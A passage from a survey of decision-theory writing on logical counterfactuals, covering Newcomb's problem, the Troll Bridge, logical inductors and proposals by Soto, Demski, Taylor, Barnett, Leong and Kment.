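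Alice considers making a commitment that she thinks might encourage cooperation. Using her heuristics, she finds a few regularities in Bob's code that suggest he would respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob, meanwhile, uses his own heuristics to predict what he would do if Alice made the commitment, and concludes that he would cooperate. He is surprised to find that she hasn't committed, and they end up not cooperating.

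As an invented example, suppose the commitment binds Alice to cooperate, and that without it both players defect and get 1 each. With the payoffs from the copy's dilemma, committing is worth 2 to Alice if Bob cooperates and 0 if he defects, so she should commit if she thinks the chance that he would cooperate is above 0.5. Her heuristics put that chance at 0.3, while Bob's put it at 0.9. She doesn't commit, he defects, and she gets the 1 that she expected. Both forecasts were about what Bob would do if Alice committed, so neither is tested. They could play like this indefinitely. According to Soto, one can build logical inductors that get stuck in the same way forever, even as their beliefs about real mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

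Talking doesn't obviously help. Suppose Alice announces, "If you say 'coconut', I will cooperate." Bob learns that Alice's program prints this sentence. To decide whether to say "coconut", he still has to judge what her program would do if he said it and if he said something else, and his heuristics for judging this may differ from hers. Forcing each agent to try unlikely actions occasionally would produce the missing evidence, but it could also disrupt a good arrangement they had already reached. The agents could also rewrite themselves to cooperate, like FairBot, whenever they can prove that the other cooperates, but each would first have to predict how the other would respond to the rewrite.

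If Bob's program takes Alice's code as an input, its output for a version of Alice with the commitment is a mathematical fact. Alice may be unable to compute it, but someone with a larger computer could find out whether Bob cooperates, which would settle the disagreement between 0.3 and 0.9. To show underdetermination and not just a shortage of computing power, the example has to be about what would follow if Alice's *present* program returned something that it doesn't return. Soto's own first premise covers Alice's second kind of question, about what Bob's fixed program does with a different input.

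### Merging the two learners

In a follow-up, Soto asks what two agents could do about a disagreement that no evidence will settle. His agents A and B have formed a coalition and must decide together whether to take an action that is slightly bad for them in itself, but which they hope would be evidence that a third agent, C, will do something they want. Suppose A thinks C is 90% likely to do it if they act and 30% likely if they don't, while B thinks C is about equally likely to do it either way. C is too complex for either of them to compute, so they can't settle the matter by finding out what C does.

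They could average their numbers, but Soto thinks they should go further and compare the heuristics that produced the numbers. They can't test these on C, but they can test them on plenty of other mathematical questions and see whose predictions are better. If A and B are both logical inductors, there are two ways to do this:

- They can take the most successful traders from each market and combine their bets. This is fairly cheap, but a trader may have done well only because its rivals were poor.
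- They can put all the traders into one new market, give each the average of its starting budgets in the two old ones, and run the market on everything that either agent has observed. Every trader then has to compete with every other. This is more thorough and much more expensive.

The cheap way may be good enough if A and B have each specialized in a different area of mathematics.

The method assumes that heuristics that worked elsewhere will also work here. Soto accepts this because people make the same assumption whenever they generalize. He also raises a problem that resembles the updateless agent's difficulty with the digit of pi. The longer the merged market runs, the better its heuristics become, but the more likely it is to learn that one of the suppositions is false. Sometimes the only way to learn a good heuristic may be to learn the fact that needs to stay unknown. Some inductor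 with a strange enough starting point would have the heuristic without the fact, but selecting that inductor would require already knowing what to look for.

A commenter asked Soto for a worked example with two near-identical players in a prisoner's dilemma, one of whom thinks they are probably correlated while the other doubts it. Soto replied that this case is more complicated because the twins are asking different questions, whereas A and B were asking the same question about C. The first twin wants to know how likely the second is to cooperate if the first does, and the second wants to know the reverse. The twins could still share their heuristics.

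A more fundamental objection was that agents shouldn't take their correlations as given. On this view, if A wants to influence C, it should look for another computation, D, that C may already be taking into account, and make its own action depend on D's result. D then works like a contract or an arbitrator. If A and C both act on its result, they are coordinated through a correlation they arranged. D doesn't need detailed information about either party, and A might have reason to keep to the arrangement even after learning what C does, because what matters is the information D had when it reached its result.

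This would replace a correlation that nobody can verify with dependence on a shared computation, for which the realist has a stronger case. But A still has to judge whether C would follow D, and what C would do if A chose a different contract. Soto's merged market has a similar limit. It would give A and B a single value for the correlation, and they would have a reason to prefer that value to their old ones if the market draws on better heuristics. But it wouldn't show that the value was true, and it is of little use to Alice and Bob unless they can first agree to merge.

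### Demski's constraints on rational counterfactuals

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski suggests that people have looked too hard for the correct way to take logical counterfactuals, which is still unknown. He proposes to assume that a wide range of counterfactuals can be rational and to ask what constraints they should satisfy. He compares this approach to the invention of probability theory. Someone working out its axioms would have gone astray by asking which beliefs are objectively correct in each situation. It was more useful to leave that question open and look for rules that any rational set of beliefs should obey, such as that the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A.

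His minimal constraint is that if an agent believes "if B were so, A would be so", and B is so, then A must be so. She can therefore test a belief about an action by taking that action. The constraint alone allows an agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Demski thinks this is too lax because, he claims, any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones would accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. So p should equal the conditional probability of a full box given that she one-boxes.

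However, agents who *calculate* p as a conditional probability refuse to cross the Troll Bridge. Demski avoids this by requiring p and the conditional probability to be equal in real situations without defining one in terms of the other, so that they can differ in a purely hypothetical one. Suppose an agent's counterfactual value for crossing is +10 and for staying put is 0. The argument that stopped earlier agents began by supposing that Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but her counterfactual value can remain at +10. She would therefore cross for a good reason, not because arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument therefore fails, Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that crossing yields −10, and the conditional expectation stays at +10 too. Since the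 two values agree, nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

Demski presents this as a proof of concept. He has no theory of why the two values would agree in general, and his own version of Newcomb's problem shows why they might not. One box holds $1, the other holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. The agent's beliefs come from a market. Most of the money in it belongs to traders who follow a causal hypothesis, on which the contents don't depend on her choice. If she is equally likely to take one box or two, one-boxing is worth $5 on this hypothesis and two-boxing is worth $6. A single trader follows the logical hypothesis, on which one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. This trader could buy a share in the payoff of one-boxing for $5 and sell a share in the payoff of two-boxing for $6.

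| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the one-boxing share | +$5 (now worth $10) | −$5 (now worth $0) |
| Gain on the two-boxing share | −$5 (now worth $11) | +$5 (now worth $1) |
| Total | $0 | $0 |
| Total if bets on the untaken action are refunded | +$5 | +$5 |

When the agent one-boxes and finds $10, the market concludes that she would have got $11 by taking both boxes. Nothing will ever show otherwise, so that price can stay at $11 forever. The trader was right about the action she took but gains nothing overall. If the market instead cancelled all bets on the action she didn't take, as it does with conditional bets, the trader would profit every time and its hypothesis would gradually take over. (A commenter wasn't convinced that the price has to move to $11, and Demski said he would be glad to be wrong about this.)

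Whether experience leaves p and q undetermined can depend on how the agent learns. Demski considers the market that stays at $11 pathological and wants a learning rule that would correct it. The researcher Sam Eisenstat suggested that the market's belief could be reasonable, because an agent that one-boxes only to explore might think the predictor rewards exploration and not one-boxing itself. Both explanations fit everything such an agent could observe. Demski also notes that a person supervising an AI system could give it feedback on options it didn't take. This would add information, but only in the form of the supervisor's counterfactual beliefs.

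The most debated objection in the comments was that the Troll Bridge problem returns. If the agent's counterfactual reasoning follows its own logic, a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that logic is inconsistent, and the original argument would go through with that logic in place of Peano arithmetic. Demski answered that his constraints are weak enough that counterfactuals need not obey anything so similar to ordinary logic. He conceded that a learner with the wrong prior might still come to trust such a logic and stop crossing.

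The commenter then asked what could make a prior wrong. If nobody can point to the faulty step in the Troll Bridge argument, it is hard to say that a learner who accepts it is mistaken. The commenter also described an agent who starts out convinced that crossing yields −10 and never crosses. On one reading she is correct, because if she crossed despite that belief, she would be doing so for a bad reason and the troll would blow up the bridge. An agent who is convinced that crossing yields +10 crosses safely and is correct too. Another participant doubted that Dutch books matter when nobody in the environment could offer the bets. Demski grants this weakness but values such arguments because they keep leading to properties that seem attractive on other grounds.

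Demski calls the theory subjective, but this doesn't commit him to treating all counterfactual beliefs as equally rational. He considers it irrational to still believe that one-boxing earns less if experience keeps showing that it earns more. He also expects an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations disagree to keep testing the action she neglects, as long as she values the information and doesn't fear disaster.

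### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

Leong also claims that counterfactuals make sense only from within the counterfactual perspective. He rejects the view, associated with David Lewis, that other possible worlds are as real as this one. He infers that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction, either an unavoidable feature of how people understand the world or a somewhat arbitrary system adopted to navigate it. But the natural way to justify this system is to say that people would do worse without it, which is itself a counterfactual.

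Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on this idea. In the winning post, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), tailcalled argues at one point that one piece of code will outperform another in expectation. Soto objected in the comments that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory, so the comparison can't be a neutral way to choose between them. The philosophical literature contains a similar loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers analyse explanation in terms of counterfactuals, and others do the reverse.

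If Leong is right, nobody can justify a set of policy-conditional beliefs to someone who has none, but it doesn't follow that all such sets are equally good. People who share some counterfactual beliefs can use them to criticize other counterfactual beliefs, just as people use some memories to correct others without proof that memory is reliable. Leong's thesis also doesn't imply that there are no facts about counterfactuals. One critic suggested a moderate realism on which only one thing happens, but something else could have happened. That would help with coin tosses, though it is hard to see how it would help with the output of a deterministic program.

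The comments on Leong's cooperation game contain a more direct argument for parity, at least between decision theories. One commenter argued that there are facts about what physical systems do and mathematical facts about the trees that game theorists draw, but no further fact about which decision theory is true. Another asked whether this would also rule out the fact that maximizing expected utility is useful. He was looking for mathematics good enough to build into an AI, and he didn't think his criteria for judging it were unreal just because they were messy.

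Some of the relevant facts don't depend on any view about counterfactuals. In the earlier example, anyone can check that the agent with p = 0.01 ended a hundred rounds far poorer than the agent with p = 0.99. Leong's circle begins when someone adds that the first agent *would have been* richer with the second agent's beliefs, or that an engineer building another agent would do better to copy the second. An engineer can hardly avoid that last judgement, and she can make it by comparing programs she really could install.

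## Replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one

An engineer who compares programs she could install never has to suppose anything impossible. Several writers want the agent to reason more like this engineer. They replace "S returns two-box" with a supposition that doesn't contradict itself, which answers the objection that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The agent still needs a source for p, the chance that box B is full if she one-boxes, and q, the chance that it is full if she two-boxes.

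### Being a different kind of agent

Schwarz has the simplest replacement. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he asks why the agent can't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary contingent claim, because some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that a functional agent is certain she follows their theory and stays certain under every supposition, and he can't find their reason for this. (He is suggesting a repair to a theory he rejects.)

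If the agent supposes only that she is a different kind of agent, she no longer has to accept the axioms of arithmetic while denying something that follows from them. But this supposition does not change what other agents do, even if they follow the same decision theory. In one of Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory, someone deciding whether to have children knows that they would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory recommends having them. Under the narrower supposition, her father's choice stays as it was and she can remain childless.

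But the supposition that separates her choice from her father's also separates it from her exact copy's. If she supposes that only she is different, the copy may still defect when she cooperates. To restore the match, she has to add that the copy is the same kind of agent as she is, whatever kind that turns out to be.

Newcomb's problem needs a similar addition, because the supposition doesn't specify how long she has been the kind of agent who one-boxes. If she has always been one, the predictor has probably noticed, and p is 0.99. If she became one a minute ago, after the predictor left, p and q both equal the chance she already gave to a full box. So p and q depend on how far back she extends the difference, and Schwarz's sentence is compatible with either answer.

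### Running a different program

In *policy-dependent source code*, one of the proposals in Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, the counterfactual world differs from the actual one long before the agent acts. Suppose a robot learns that her source code is program A, which in fact returns "one-box". She believes that if she took both boxes, her code would be something other than A. Her programmers would have written something else, and something would have led them to do so. Taylor expects that tracing these causes back would eventually lead to different random events, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or the robot's being someone else, all of which are at least possible.

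This also deals with the spurious proof that made an agent take $5 over $10. That proof works by deriving what the agent's code returns. For Taylor's robot, the derivation doesn't determine what she would get by taking the other bill, because if she took it, she wouldn't be running that code. She therefore doesn't need the chicken rule.

In Newcomb's problem, the robot supposes that she two-boxes and so has some other program, B. If the predictor reads her code, then under this supposition it has read B. Anyone with a large enough computer can check what the predictor's method yields when applied to B. This is an improvement on asking what would follow if her actual program, A, returned something it doesn't.

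The difficulty is that many programs two-box. A commenter suggested using the one that is like A except that it returns a different action here. Taylor accepted this as one way to fill in the proposal but agreed that the alternative code is underdetermined. In most decision problems it makes no difference which program the robot picks, but one can invent a version of Newcomb's problem where it does. Suppose the predictor skims the code, notes which decision theory it uses and skips any exceptions. If B is A with one added line, "take both boxes today", the predictor expects one-boxing and q is close to 1, whereas q is close to 0 if a causal decision theorist wrote all of B.

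Taylor thinks the robot's model of the world might pair each policy with probabilities for what the robot would observe. She acknowledges that such a model already contains policy counterfactuals, which physics constrains but does not fully determine. So p and q are in the model before the robot starts to deliberate. Taylor regards learning a good model as a problem for every approach.

Demski's first objection concerns an agent who is updateless about logic as well as observations. There is no reason to expect the beliefs she had before doing any reasoning to connect programs correctly with what they do, because making that connection requires learning logical facts. Taylor answered that her own agent learns logical facts freely and is updateless only about observations. That agent would presumably refuse to pay in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi once she had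 calculated the digit.

Demski's second objection is that a consistent world may be a poor guide to the actual one. Suppose an agent has gone left many times and always found $10, and now considers going right, which would bring $5. It has to imagine a program that goes right despite everything the agent has learned. The most likely world containing such a program may be very different from the agent's own, and going right there might bring $100. Demski sketched how this could lead an agent to go right about one time in ten forever, imitating a luckier version of itself, though he said his account of the agent's reasoning was loose.

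Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer choosing the worse option, as a logical counterfactual requires. She also expected her proposal to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat what sort of agent someone is as a consequence of their policy. She has since written that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

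### The physical origin of a policy

If supposing a different choice changes the past, the agent needs to know where the changes stop. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, gives a definite answer. Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory* uses the formula

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(Policy = a)) × u(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, and "Policy = a" means that the agent is the kind of agent who takes action a in this problem. This looks like the functional formula, but the policy is now a physical thing, so the diagram contains only ordinary causes and effects.

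In a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to her act, another from her policy to the prediction, and a third from the prediction to box B. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole diagram, but she intervenes on the act, which doesn't affect the box, whereas Barnett's agent intervenes on the policy, which affects both the act and the box. The values p = 0.99 and q = 0.01 come from the arrow between policy and prediction. An experimenter could test this arrow, unlike one between logical facts, by building agents with different policies and letting the predictor study them.

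Barnett places the policy at the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. Without a limit like this, the policy in a deterministic universe might turn out to be the universe's initial state. Barnett wants the agent to have control over her source code but not over the researcher who wrote it.

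The date matters in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original code. He can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 unless the AI pays him $100, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it never pays. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a causal agent who chooses policies would not rewrite itself, because nothing it does now can affect the copy. Barnett disagrees, arguing that the AI's policy is its original code, which produced the copy, so supposing a policy of refusal changes what the researcher finds when he reads the copy.

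Barnett's answer also divides the prisoner's dilemma against a copy into two cases. In the first, a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The whiteboard algorithm is then the policy of both agents, so p is 1, q is 0, and they cooperate. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently arrive at the same algorithm. Each agent's policy is now its own student's design, which has no effect on the other student's, so p equals q and the agents defect. An agent who knows that both run the same algorithm on the same problem can rule out any outcome in which they choose differently. But she still holds the other's choice fixed, so she gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get by cooperating. A purely causal diagram cannot represent the match between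 two algorithms that were designed independently.

Even within one agent, it can be hard to say what belongs to the policy. Barnett treats the smoking lesion as a cause of the agent's policy. The agent can't change the lesion by choosing differently, so she smokes. If the lesion were part of her policy, she would have to abstain. Barnett admits that the line between a policy and its causes "appears worryingly arbitrary". The agent also has to decide which observations to take into account. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, with $5 at stake against $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay if she considers the result of the coin toss and pays if she ignores it. Barnett has the agent ignore whatever she observed between acquiring her policy and acting, but concedes that no compelling argument supports this in counterfactual mugging.

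### Conditionals without counterfactuals

Taylor's other proposal, *counterfactual nonrealism*, doesn't use alternative programs. It holds that there are no facts about what would have happened. The agent doesn't yet know what she will do and believes that it is up to her. She can use material conditionals to work out what must follow if she takes an action, then choose the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility.

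With a perfect predictor, "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I two-box, I get $1,000" both follow from the premise that the prediction matches the choice. That premise therefore makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, neither amount is guaranteed. We then have to add a premise that the chance of a full box is 99% if the agent one-boxes, which is just the value of p.

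Taylor accepts that agents of this kind would probably need the chicken rule, and that the Troll Bridge is a problem for them. Demski pointed out another difficulty for agents who choose policies. In counterfactual mugging, an agent might represent the policy of paying as the material conditional "if the coin lands heads, I pay". Suppose she thinks that she would pay on heads only 10% of the time. The conditional is true in the 50% of cases where the coin lands tails and in another 5% where it lands heads and she pays. If she assumes that the conditional is true, the chance of tails rises from 50% to 91%, even though adopting a policy can't influence a fair coin. Taylor's answer is that the agent should already have updated on the observation, but an agent who does that is no longer choosing updatelessly.

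Demski would prefer to use conditional probabilities, and to take them as basic instead of calculating them as the ratio of two other probabilities. He claims that an agent that does this can escape both the spurious proof and the Troll Bridge problem. But nothing would determine the value of p for an agent certain to two-box, as with other ways of conditioning on something that has probability zero.

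Taylor has also modelled the choice between $5 and $10 in *linear logic*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) describes as a refinement of ordinary logic that treats formulas as resources. A reasoner can generally use each premise only once, whereas in ordinary logic she can reuse it freely. For example, if a dollar buys tea and a dollar buys coffee, someone with one dollar can get either drink but not both. Similarly, an agent could use a single choice to take the $5 or the $10, and using it on one wouldn't make every statement about the other trivially true.

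The linear-logic model doesn't need an endless search for proofs, and it works for an agent who doesn't know her own source code. Taylor notes the drawback that it then ignores any dependence that comes from the code. That dependence is what matters in Newcomb's problem, so the modeller would have to write it into the premises, and the rules of linear logic allow different ways of doing so. One modeller might let the agent exchange her choice for $1,000,000 by one-boxing or for $1,000 by two-boxing. A causal decision theorist would start with a box that is already full or already empty, and let the agent exchange her choice for that box with or without the extra $1,000.

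*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a reply to Taylor, says it is unimpressive that the model avoids the spurious proof. It argues that the proof causes trouble only because people used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" to reuse systems built for proofs, and that this bug is so specific that a formalism without it shouldn't be hard to invent.

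### Forgetting what one knows

Leong keeps ordinary logic and removes some of the agent's knowledge. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he starts from the idea that a counterfactual should describe a consistent world. In his view, the causal decision theorist's counterfactual worlds are inconsistent because they contain someone who has a defector's character until the decision and then magically cooperates. Functional decision theory removes some of the inconsistency but still supposes that a function f returns b when it really returns a. Leong would replace f everywhere it appears with a different function that does return b and resembles f in certain respects. He leaves specifying those respects for later work.

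Sometimes only one choice is consistent with what the agent knows. This happens in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. Once the agent sees the million, it is certain that she one-boxes, so there is nothing left to decide. Leong has her erase her knowledge of her choice, which means that she must also erase the sight of the money. Two consistent possibilities remain. Either she is an agent who one-boxes, sees the million and gets it, or she is one who two-boxes, sees an empty box and gets $1,000. She prefers the first. (The predictor can't put a two-boxer in front of a full box, so Leong has her simulate the agent's response to an *input* that represents one.)

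The same method works for the choice between $5 and $10. An agent who remembers that she maximizes utility can only take the $10. If she forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some unknown probability, she can compare all the possible probabilities and choose zero. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though she had forgotten.

The agent mustn't erase too much of what she knows about herself, though. Suppose that after one-boxing she will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing between nothing and $10 million. If she has forgotten how she makes decisions, one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff, because some one-boxers will go on to take $1,000 and others $2,000. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

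Consistency doesn't determine which facts to erase. Suppose an agent knows that she one-boxes, that the prediction is correct and that the box is full. She could forget her choice and the contents of the box but remember that the prediction is correct, which gives p = 1 and q = 0. Or she could forget her choice and the accuracy of the prediction but remember that the box is full, which gives p = q = 1. Both sets of worlds are consistent, but she one-boxes on the first and two-boxes on the second. With the original predictor, who is right only 99% of the time, "I two-box and the box is full" is consistent with everything the agent knows, so she also needs probabilities for the consistent worlds.

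Leong acknowledges that he assumes a causal model that already identifies the agent. He thinks starting there is much easier than deriving dependence from the atoms of the universe. In Newcomb's problem, this model includes the link between the agent and the predictor.

### Weighing determinism

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also has the agent ignore worlds that don't fit, but his test depends on causation rather than on what she remembers. A fact is *unaffected* if her decision has no causal influence on it, as with past events and laws of nature. Kment holds that she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts.

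His motivation is a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or not. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that she doesn't raise it.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Doesn't raise it | +$1 | −$10 |

P is about the past and the laws, so a standard causal decision theorist holds it fixed. Raising the arm is then better whether P is true or false. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she doesn't, P is true and she wins $1. Kment's agent ignores the two impossible outcomes and keeps her arm down.

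The general result is a mixture of two older theories. For an option A,

U(A) = w × E(A) + (1 − w) × C(A).

E(A) is the option's value according to evidential decision theory if the unaffected facts determine what she does. C(A) is its value according to causal decision theory if they don't. The weight w is her probability that they do determine it, given that A is compatible with them.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty, and that the predictor is 99% accurate. Kment gives the figures in the first and last rows below. The other figures follow from his formula if the predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on determinism and the agent thinks that, if the past determined her choice, it is equally likely to have determined either one.

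| Probability that the past determines her act | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1% | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 50% | $663,333 | $337,667 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing overtakes two-boxing at about 0.2%, so even someone who is nearly certain that her act isn't determined should take one box.

Kment contributes a rule for combining two pairs of values for p and q, one causal and one evidential. In the causal pair, both values are the agent's existing probability that the box is full. In the evidential pair, they are conditional probabilities, which Kment's story specifies by making the agent 99% confident in the prediction given either choice.

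Critics might find the rule's sensitivity to determinism implausible. An agent who is certain that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance, without quite determining it, belongs in the first row of the table. If she becomes certain that the past determines her act, she jumps to the last. Kment replies that her values jump because the relevant conditional probabilities do. Before she is certain of determinism, both options are compatible with the unaffected facts, so assuming that one of them is possible gives her no information about the box. Once she is certain, assuming that an option is possible amounts to assuming that she takes it.

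A deterministic program that runs on reliable hardware and knows that its code and inputs determine its output belongs in the last row from the start. For that program, Kment's theory coincides with evidential decision theory, so the program one-boxes, but it also gives up smoking if it still regards smoking as evidence of the lesion. If the program works out that it will two-box, the probability that one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts falls to zero, so p is undefined.
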